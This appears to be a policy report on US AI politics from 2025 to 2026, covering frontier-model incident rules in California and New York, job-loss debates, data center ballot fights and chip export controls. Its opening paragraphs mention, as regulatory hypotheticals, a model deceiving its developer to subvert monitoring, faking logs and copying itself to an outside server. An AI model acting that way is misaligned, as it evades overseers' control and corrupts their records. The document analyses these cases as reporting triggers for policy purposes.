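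Separate criteria determine whether the developer has to report an incident. Loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of theft or unauthorized copying of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The only kind of incident that must be reported even if no one is harmed is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

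A model that disabled its monitoring and faked the logs might therefore trigger a report, but one that copied itself to an outside server through an existing security gap and was deleted an hour later probably would not. The developer might still mention the copying in the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments that it sends to the state, by default every three months. These summaries must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models.

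New York's first version handled the escape better because it did not require that anyone be hurt. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) counted a model acting "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident, along with theft or escape of its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's legislators also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. People who fear losing control of AI would most want governments to hear about harmless escapes, since those warnings come in time to prevent harm.

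If trading systems built on a frontier model all sold at once and wiped out $2 trillion in share value, the crash would not qualify as a catastrophe, mainly because the definition excludes losses in share value, but also because selling shares isn't one of the listed crimes. The exclusion mentions only "equity", however, so if a model acting alone stole $2 billion in bonds or cryptocurrency, the theft would qualify. The definition therefore treats economic loss as catastrophic only when property is lost through a few kinds of misconduct.

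The definition doesn't cover the United States falling behind China in AI, because that involves no single incident and no model misbehaving. People worried about national defeat might also care about a gap in the reporting rules. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the developer would have to report it as an incident only if someone died or was injured as a result. The first version of New York's law would have required a report if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Both final laws make large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but neither sets a standard of protection.

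### The European code covers more

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" rather than "catastrophic" risks, a much broader category. These include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in the American laws, but CSIS notes that they also include societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

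The code's thresholds for reporting are much lower. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to people's health, rights or property or to the environment. A single death can be enough, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk requires at least 51 casualties. In the cyberattack case, the company might still have to report even if humans directed the model. A harmless escape might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how the model got out. China taking the lead would not count under either the code or California's law.

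Broader definitions of harm have not always come with heavier duties for companies. SB 1047 had a shorter list of harms than the European rules, but it would have required shutdown powers and placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power. European legislators never considered such measures, and experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

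### A wider definition, with lighter duties

The two versions of New York's bill make an unusually clean comparison, because they had the same sponsors and the bill changed in less than a year under pressure from one governor.

| | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
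| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding share value | More than $1 billion, excluding share value |
| Model evading control | Something to test for | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
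| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No |

In most respects, the amended act defines catastrophe more broadly than the first version. It counts smaller disasters and lists evading control as a separate cause. As Gluck points out, it also drops a clause that counted harm by a human attacker only if the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" and the attack was a probable consequence of them. While the definition broadened, the ban on release disappeared and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90 percent, so the companies fighting the bill were evidently not very worried about what it called a catastrophe.

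New York kept some of its own duties. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. The office can also write new rules, which California's agencies mostly can't. The bill's supporters got these powers and the shorter reporting deadline in return for the weaker text.

Legislators weakened California's bill in much the same way. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. A large developer must still publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and must summarize its risk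 assessments when it releases a model.

SB 53 also regulates models by their size, which was one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold and adds one for company revenue. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Newsom signed the law anyway, so he either cared less about the size problem than he had said or found it tolerable in a law that required only transparency.

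**Votes and party lines**

The Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats and Republicans held ten, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. In September, the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, probably along party lines.

The text had changed in between. In May the bill mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After Newsom's expert group published its final report in June, Wiener added duties based on its recommendations. Republican support apparently fell once the bill imposed substantial duties on companies. The race argument and lobbying may have contributed, but the order of events fits the wider pattern, in which legislators agree about a danger until a bill puts the burden of preventing it on someone.

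The Assembly was less partisan. SB 53, the lighter bill, did somewhat better there with both parties than SB 1047 had the year before. It passed 59 to 7 with at least four Republicans in favor, while SB 1047 had passed 48 to 16 with two.

New York is a partial exception to this pattern. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, among the 17 Senate sponsors of the strict June version. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states, so Republican opposition could not have blocked either bill. The governors who vetoed SB 1047 and weakened the RAISE Act were Democrats. Party control explains little of what happened in these two states, although it helps explain why the White House tried to override them.

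**Where the companies stood**

Companies objected much less to SB 53 than to SB 1047. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose the final law but stressed that they wanted one federal standard. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, two business groups, still opposed it in September 2025. CalChamber and the technology group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though they may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

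Self-interest is enough to explain this. Anthropic already did most of what the law required, so it would have to change little, and the law would bind competitors that did less. New York's June bill would have banned some releases. City & State New York's *Albany Agenda* (2025) reported that technology companies lobbied intensely at the last minute. The two bills described similar disasters, and companies accepted one and fought the other mainly because of how much the state could make them do.

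### Does a law that can pass do enough?

CSIS compared six state bills on frontier models with the European code, an international set of company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that copied what leading companies already did had become law. No current bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have created a "lock-in effect", since other states' bills quickly became more like it after it passed.

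The finding is useful, but it rests on a handful of bills that influenced one another. Hochul reportedly used California's text as a threat, so New York's law is not independent evidence that only light rules can pass. A stricter rule can survive in some states, however. In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which makes outside evaluations compulsory, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had both removed.

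In a paper written after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, called the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Its main complaint was that the law makes developers follow their published plans but doesn't require the plans to be any good. A company could legally write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". If it later regretted a promise, it could publish a weaker plan with an explanation.

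The Assembly's own analysis supports this reading, since it says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The law may even reward vague promises, because a company can be penalized for breaking a specific commitment, and one that commits to little avoids that risk. Publicity creates some pressure to promise more, since employees, journalists and customers can compare the plans, and a developer that admitted to doing nothing would look bad. But any company that published a plan before the law already faced that pressure.

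Americans for Responsible Innovation also found no regular checks on whether companies keep their promises, no quick way to update the law and no emergency powers. The difficulty of updating would matter most in a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could revise SB 53, but a federal law that copied it and overrode the states might stay unchanged for a decade. The group considered New York's June version a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and banned releases that carried unreasonable risks. Hochul's amendments then removed both requirements.

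The two assessments are compatible. SB 53 could pass with little industry resistance largely because it sets no standard, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to that omission. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator." Putting companies' current practice into law does little good if that practice is weak, and CSIS cites evidence that it is. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

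In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organizations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have had to withhold Mythos only if the company's own published framework required it, and the penalty for releasing the model in breach of that framework could not have exceeded $1 million per violation.

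## 2025 to 2026: job loss and economic damage as catastrophe

AI could put millions of people out of work without meeting California's or New York's definition of catastrophic risk, whose $1 billion threshold covers only property damage. Many politicians and voters worried more about economic harm than about the harms those definitions cover. They made three different claims in similar language: AI will destroy jobs, regulation will destroy growth, and a collapse in AI investment will damage the economy. Someone can believe all three, but each supports different policies.

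### Warnings about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. That November Senator Josh Hawley gave the same range, crediting unnamed experts, and said AI was "already replacing American workers".

Hawley was announcing the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Under the bill, major companies and federal agencies would report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign that both parties were worried about jobs even as the Trump administration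 promoted AI for American competitiveness. The bill is easier for both parties to support because it would not stop companies from replacing workers or give those workers money.

Official statistics contain little information about AI's role in job losses. In March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner and other senators suggested adding questions about AI to the main federal labor surveys, such as how many hires, job postings and layoffs resulted directly from a business's use of AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

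Without such data, researchers have to compare occupations. In August 2025, three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole. The findings are compatible, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. They give some support to Amodei's worry about entry-level jobs, but not to the idea that mass unemployment had begun. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may also have hurt young office workers, so AI's share of the decline is uncertain.

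The Hawley–Warner bill would help, but employers would decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. A company that had hired too many people might attribute its layoffs to AI, while another might leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. The reports could also miss people who lose their jobs because their employer's competitor uses AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, also predicted enormous job losses, but he wanted to go much further than the reporting rule Hawley sponsored. In October 2025 he released a staff report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The following March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. By June, lawmakers in more than ten states had introduced bills to pause construction, according to The Philadelphia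 Inquirer (2026).

An earlier survey of local officials also found that the parties differed more over remedies than over fears. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of about 500 elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Of these officials, 48 percent expected AI to reduce jobs in their own communities and 17 percent expected it to increase them. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations of AI's effects, but Democrats were more willing to back regulation, wage subsidies and a stronger safety net. Overall, 76 percent supported retraining and 58 percent opposed a universal basic income.

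### Lost growth, and the fear of a bust

People who warn that regulation will destroy growth, as JD Vance did in Paris, treat AI as a source of economic development. President Trump made a local version of this argument in August 2026, when he said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want a data center "because the jobs are enormous", and so were the taxes (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). The argument supports federal help for builders, limits on state AI laws, and opposition to moratoriums. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, told voters that they "don't need a yearlong moratorium".

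PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that the promised jobs are real but fewer than the industry's advocates claim. In Ohio, the state's largest business organization announced a report crediting data centers with more than $9 billion of the state's economic output in 2025, Kasler (2026) wrote in *Voters pushed back on data centers*. That estimate of the data centers' contribution is little help in working out what a particular rule would cost. A construction ban could prevent some future growth of this kind, while a requirement to test frontier models for dangerous abilities would leave nearly all the data centers running.

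The third claim, about a bust, starts from the same dependence on AI spending. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said that the AI boom had become "dangerously intertwined with the U.S. economy". It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that American AI investment would reach about $600 billion in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's output. Six of the biggest data center companies had also committed to nearly $1.5 trillion in purchases and a similar amount in leases. In the scenario it describes, voters revolt against data centers, politicians restrict them, AI companies run short of computing power, and investors begin to doubt that the spending will pay off.

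On this account, the danger of a bust is a reason to leave data centers alone, but if the boom is fragile, governments also have reason to protect the public from its collapse. For example, the Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill from June 2026, would require state regulators to consider whether to make large data centers pay for the power lines and substations built to serve them, even if the owner later cancels the project, and whether to require financial guarantees before construction.

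Doubts about the companies' finances can also make people distrust their safety warnings. After AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Wimbish and Dayen suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that heavy spending at Anthropic and OpenAI "could be the real reason". The companies can have both financial and safety motives, and being short of money would not make their AI systems any safer.

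### Who speaks of threat in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave*, the September 2026 study of parliamentary debate, gives the broadest view of how fears about jobs vary by party. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation in many languages produced 19,411 candidates, from which a Google language model picked out the 5,317 speeches that concerned AI and work. The model also labeled whether each speech presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and which remedies the speaker proposed. It was not given the speaker's party family. On 538 speeches that a researcher had coded by hand, the model agreed with the researcher about relevance 97.8 percent of the time.

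Party families differed sharply. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties spoke of opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches and of threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned opportunity and threat at similar rates, and greens leaned toward threat. The radical right's optimism is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties.

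Speakers who saw a threat usually proposed regulation or restriction, and those who saw an opportunity usually proposed investment. Across all the speeches, enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2 percent of proposed responses, regulation 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 percent. Parliaments therefore proposed very little to replace lost income, even though they were discussing lost livelihoods. The proposed regulation was often about issues other than unemployment, and its largest topic, at 36.1 percent, was protecting copyright, creative work and the media.

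The study did not match speeches to roll calls, so it can't show whether any of this talk affected votes. It also cautions that enacted policy depends on coalition bargaining, courts, unions and organized interests. Where a parliament has two chambers, the study generally used the lower one, so the American speeches come from the House and leave out Hawley, Warner and Sanders. Politicians' speeches also don't show how voters respond to warnings about jobs, which takes experiments to measure. The data end in April 2026, before the House voted on data centers and before most of that year's local ballots.

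### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

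Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trenton passed a ban by 80 percent to 20, and its organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon complex. In Wilmington, about 80 percent of voters rejected rezoning land for a data center. Perry's voters took a milder approach, and more than 87 percent of them wanted developers to give the village financial guarantees in return for tax breaks. Rogelberg (2026) reported these results in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. One Wisconsin community will now put any development costing more than $450 million to a vote. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

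*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes concerns about electricity bills, water depletion and air pollution. Fear of superintelligence had little to do with the opposition. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Levy reported that in rural areas, conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups because both worried about drought, pollution and shrinking farmland.

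Secret ballots can't show how each party's supporters voted, and towns that hold a vote on data centers are probably angrier about them than most. But other evidence suggests that the coalition crosses party lines. In Wisconsin, 62 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. Vikki Goodwin, a Texas state representative running for lieutenant governor, told Straight Arrow that she hadn't seen an issue bring "such bipartisan coalescing" in a long time (*Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*).

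Politicians in both parties changed their positions on data centers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, promised to try to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year, and New York's Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor and a Trump ally, attacked his Democratic opponent for wanting to make the state an AI data hub. Trump continued to defend data centers as essential to beating China, but Abbott and Tiffany broke with him on the issue. The harm from losing an AI race is distant and disputed, and less visible to families than their electricity bills.

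### Do power bills crowd out rules for frontier models?

In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, 2026). Its lead sponsors, Colorado Republican Gabe Evans and Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, were both in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). House Republicans presented the bill as a way to make data center companies pay instead of "hardworking American families" (Speaker Mike Johnson's office, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026).

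The near-unanimous vote is less impressive given how limited the bill is. It covers only sites that draw at least 100 megawatts, and state regulators could refuse to charge those sites for new equipment if they explained why in writing. States that had already held a proceeding on such charges would be exempt, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. That probably excuses many of the places with the most data centers. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the election (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

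Three days before the House vote, Johnson said on television that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. The timing gives some support to the idea that power bills displace frontier safety, since Republican leaders could show voters they were acting on AI without placing any duty on frontier developers. But Johnson objected to a moratorium because of China, and nothing suggests that he would have scheduled a vote on a strict frontier bill if data centers had been popular.

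The two causes also call for different remedies. Companies can settle a dispute about electricity by paying for it, and they have started offering to do so. In August Meta announced a $1 billion fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the industry had to show that each community "gets a good deal". A town may then drop its opposition, and the company can train any model there. Paying the town would not reduce the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

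A construction ban comes closer to what people worried about loss of control want, because a shortage of computing power could slow the development of more capable models. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that people who really fear extinction should accept blunt remedies with bad side effects, as cancer patients accept chemotherapy. By that reasoning, they should welcome the ballot measures. However, a local ban mostly moves construction to another town unless many places adopt one, and it does not affect data centers already running. It also restricts data centers used for streaming television as much as those used to train frontier models.

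Safety advocates could also lose some support from organized labor if they ally with opponents of data centers. Building trades unions are growing quickly because of data center construction, and their members often attend town meetings to answer residents' complaints. The unions have little reason to oppose safety tests for frontier models, but a moratorium on construction would put many of their members out of work.

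## 2022 to 2026: chip export controls, a restriction the race argument supports

A ban on new data centers limits computing power in the United States, and its opponents can say it helps China. Export controls instead limit computing power in China, and they have often had the support of politicians who reject most rules for American developers. The current controls began in October 2022. By early December 2026, Congress was close to writing stricter controls into law, with sponsors from both parties.

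Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Withholding those chips from China appeals to people who fear defeat by China, because it slows the rival without imposing anything on OpenAI or Google. It also appeals to people who fear losing control of AI, because fewer developers can then build the most dangerous systems, and a longer American lead may give researchers more time to learn how to control them. China hawks want to keep that lead, while safety advocates would give up part of it to go slower, but both can support chip controls without settling that disagreement.

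At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, separated the question of regulating AI from the question of keeping it from China's military. She said that Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", then added that, whatever people thought about regulation, she had never met a Democrat or Republican who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, had just said that losing the AI race was "not an option" and told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both statements.

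### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Commerce Department's 2022 rules required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and officials usually denied applications. The rules identified the chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. The department restricted those versions too a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

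President Trump tightened the rules at first, then began to bargain over them. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China by requiring licenses. It reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. Taking a share of the revenue makes sense for an ordinary export but little sense for chips that could decide which country dominates the world, because the payment doesn't make them any less useful to China.

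The H200 licenses the administration granted in May 2026 mattered less than either side had expected. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the licenses had not generated much interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue in the second quarter. Meanwhile, more advanced chips were reaching China through third countries despite the administration's efforts to stop them.

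In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it as part of its annual defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and the final version left it out. According to Banks's press release, published as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the administration put the act's core principles into its January 2026 rule on the H200. That description is generous, because the rule also opened the Chinese market to a chip that earlier controls had kept out.

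The GAIN AI Act could also have worked against the aims of people who fear losing control of AI. Chips that don't go to China can go to American developers, who may then build more capable models sooner. Export controls slow AI development worldwide only if the chips withheld from China don't speed it up elsewhere.

### Three bills in the defense act

In July 2026 Banks announced that his new AI Overwatch Act was in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Republicans also agreed to include two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms as they stood in early December, and Roll Call names the sponsors of the other two bills.

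| Bill | Main provisions | Lead senators |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Jim Banks (R) |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Tom Cotton (R) |
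| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match American limits on selling China chipmaking equipment, or their companies face American controls | Pete Ricketts (R), Jim Risch (R), Chuck Schumer (D), Andy Kim (D) |

Warren backs all three. The AI Overwatch Act also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips by renting time in data centers in other countries. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported that provision. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which now lets companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

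Congress has held few recorded votes on the chip measures themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the tracking bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. The full House passed its defense bill in July by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But members were voting on that year's whole military budget, so the close result is almost no evidence of their views on chips. If the measures become law inside the final NDAA, most members may never have to vote on them separately.

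The defense bill gives the chip measures a way around presidential opposition. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law through the annual defense bill in 2022. Supporters of a frontier safety bill could try this route too, but like the sponsors of the chip bills, they would first need the committee chairs to agree.

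Republicans could support the chip bills out of loyalty to President Trump, and Democrats could support them as a rebuke to him. Banks said his bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy" by extending the existing ban on the best chips. Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said in September that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", and urged Republicans to hold votes on the bills while the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Both men used the national-defeat meaning of catastrophe, but they disagreed about who was making that defeat more likely.

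Banks's bill would also order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China. A safety advocate who supports the bill because it might provide more time would also be supporting a plan to race faster.

### Does selling chips arm China or keep it dependent?

People who agree that China must not win the AI race disagree about whether selling it chips would help it win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese technology, as Curi reported in *Willful blindness* (2026). Software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run easily on Huawei's, so developers who start with Nvidia have a reason to stay. David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, so by his definition each customer Huawei gains is a small loss for the United States.

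China hawks worry more about what customers do with the chips. Banks said the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". A chip that keeps a Chinese company loyal to Nvidia can also be used to train a military model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sides with the hawks on this point. He says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

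The case for withholding chips depends heavily on how soon the race might be decided. Someone who expects a decisive advantage within two or three years should favor withholding them now, since Huawei probably couldn't replace them in time. A ban might also give Huawei a protected home market and the money to catch up, which is a greater concern for someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial rivalry.

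Weak demand for H200s weakens Nvidia's argument, since selling chips can't keep China dependent if its companies don't want them. Those companies may have been responding to pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips. But smugglers evidently still had buyers for better chips, which suggests that Huawei did not yet offer a full substitute. That supports the hawks' view that the best chips are worth withholding. It also suggests that smuggling and remote access are bigger gaps in the controls than the H200 licenses were.

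The wider industry turned the race argument against the bills. Groups representing major AI companies and their suppliers, with Anthropic an exception, argued that the measures would stifle innovation and hand AI supremacy to competitors. In a September letter, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, said the tracking bill would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted". Yet Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track chips for American audits. Foreign buyers might well dislike having their chips tracked by another government, but Nvidia evidently thought it could require this and still keep those customers.

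Trump's cabinet may also be divided. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed over chip exports. In November, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate Banking Committee to question the two together. The White House says its export controls are the strictest in modern history.

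### What the Nvidia hearings changed

The hearings followed a scandal that had already damaged Nvidia's standing with Republicans. On November 12 Huang resigned over an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China. He later told House members that he hadn't believed she was an intelligence asset, had not knowingly shared confidential information with her, and did not think Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, at Trump's urging.

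On the day of the resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus for limiting chip exports to China was growing in Congress (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). This was consistent with his opposition to a moratorium on AI development, since chip limits restrict China rather than American developers.

House members interviewed Huang for 12 hours on December 1. Afterwards John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House's China committee, said Nvidia "does not take national security considerations seriously". Two days later Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the chip bills to the defense bill.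 He gave it shortly before the Senate hearing began, so Huang's testimony that day can't have persuaded him, though the scandal might have.

At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His position on legislation seems to have softened. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

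The coalition predated the scandal. Both parties had supported chip limits in committee in March, and by July Republicans had agreed to attach the bills. But the GAIN AI Act had got at least as far in 2025 before Nvidia and the White House defeated it. Banks talked about beating China in both years. The most visible change in late 2026 was that Nvidia became harder for Republicans to defend, which weakened the opposition. The scandal and the weakened lobby therefore explain the bills' better prospects more convincingly than the talk of beating China does.

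In early December, it was still unclear whether the measures would pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65 percent. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips.

Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He meant companies that sell chips, but the same concern would support mandatory standards for protecting frontier models from theft. Such standards would burden the companies that are supposed to win the race, which may be why the agreement on chips hasn't extended to model security.

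### Could chip controls make it affordable to slow down?

Amodei has connected export controls to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping their growth. He would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but thinks that unlikely. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes his alternative, in which democracies would pace their own developers through strong regulation. They would also control chip exports, improve security at AI laboratories, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Together these measures would "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies".

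Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and that pacing sets them back by four months of progress a year. If China continues at full speed, the lead is gone in 18 months. If export controls and better security set Chinese developers back by the same amount, both sides go slower and the lead stays at six months. A politician who rejects pacing because of China would then have to show that the controls don't work, or that even a small risk of losing the lead is too great.

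The plan depends on the controls delaying Chinese developers and on American developers slowing down. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient models, so the controls might delay them by less than four months. Smuggling and rented data centers would shorten the delay further. None of the three chip bills requires American developers to slow down, and if they didn't, Congress would have adopted only the half of Amodei's plan that suits China hawks. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of computing power, so it would gain from the controls even if nobody slowed down.

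Critics of export controls say they intensify the race. A government that sees a rival trying to hold back its industry has reason to invest heavily in domestic chips and to suspect that any safety proposal is another attempt at containment. China's public statements support the first half of this argument better than the second. After the Senate moved to include the bills, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy, told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He complained about trade and supply chains but did not say that the bills would rule out an agreement on AI safety. Xi still visited Washington two months later, although the bills had not yet become law.

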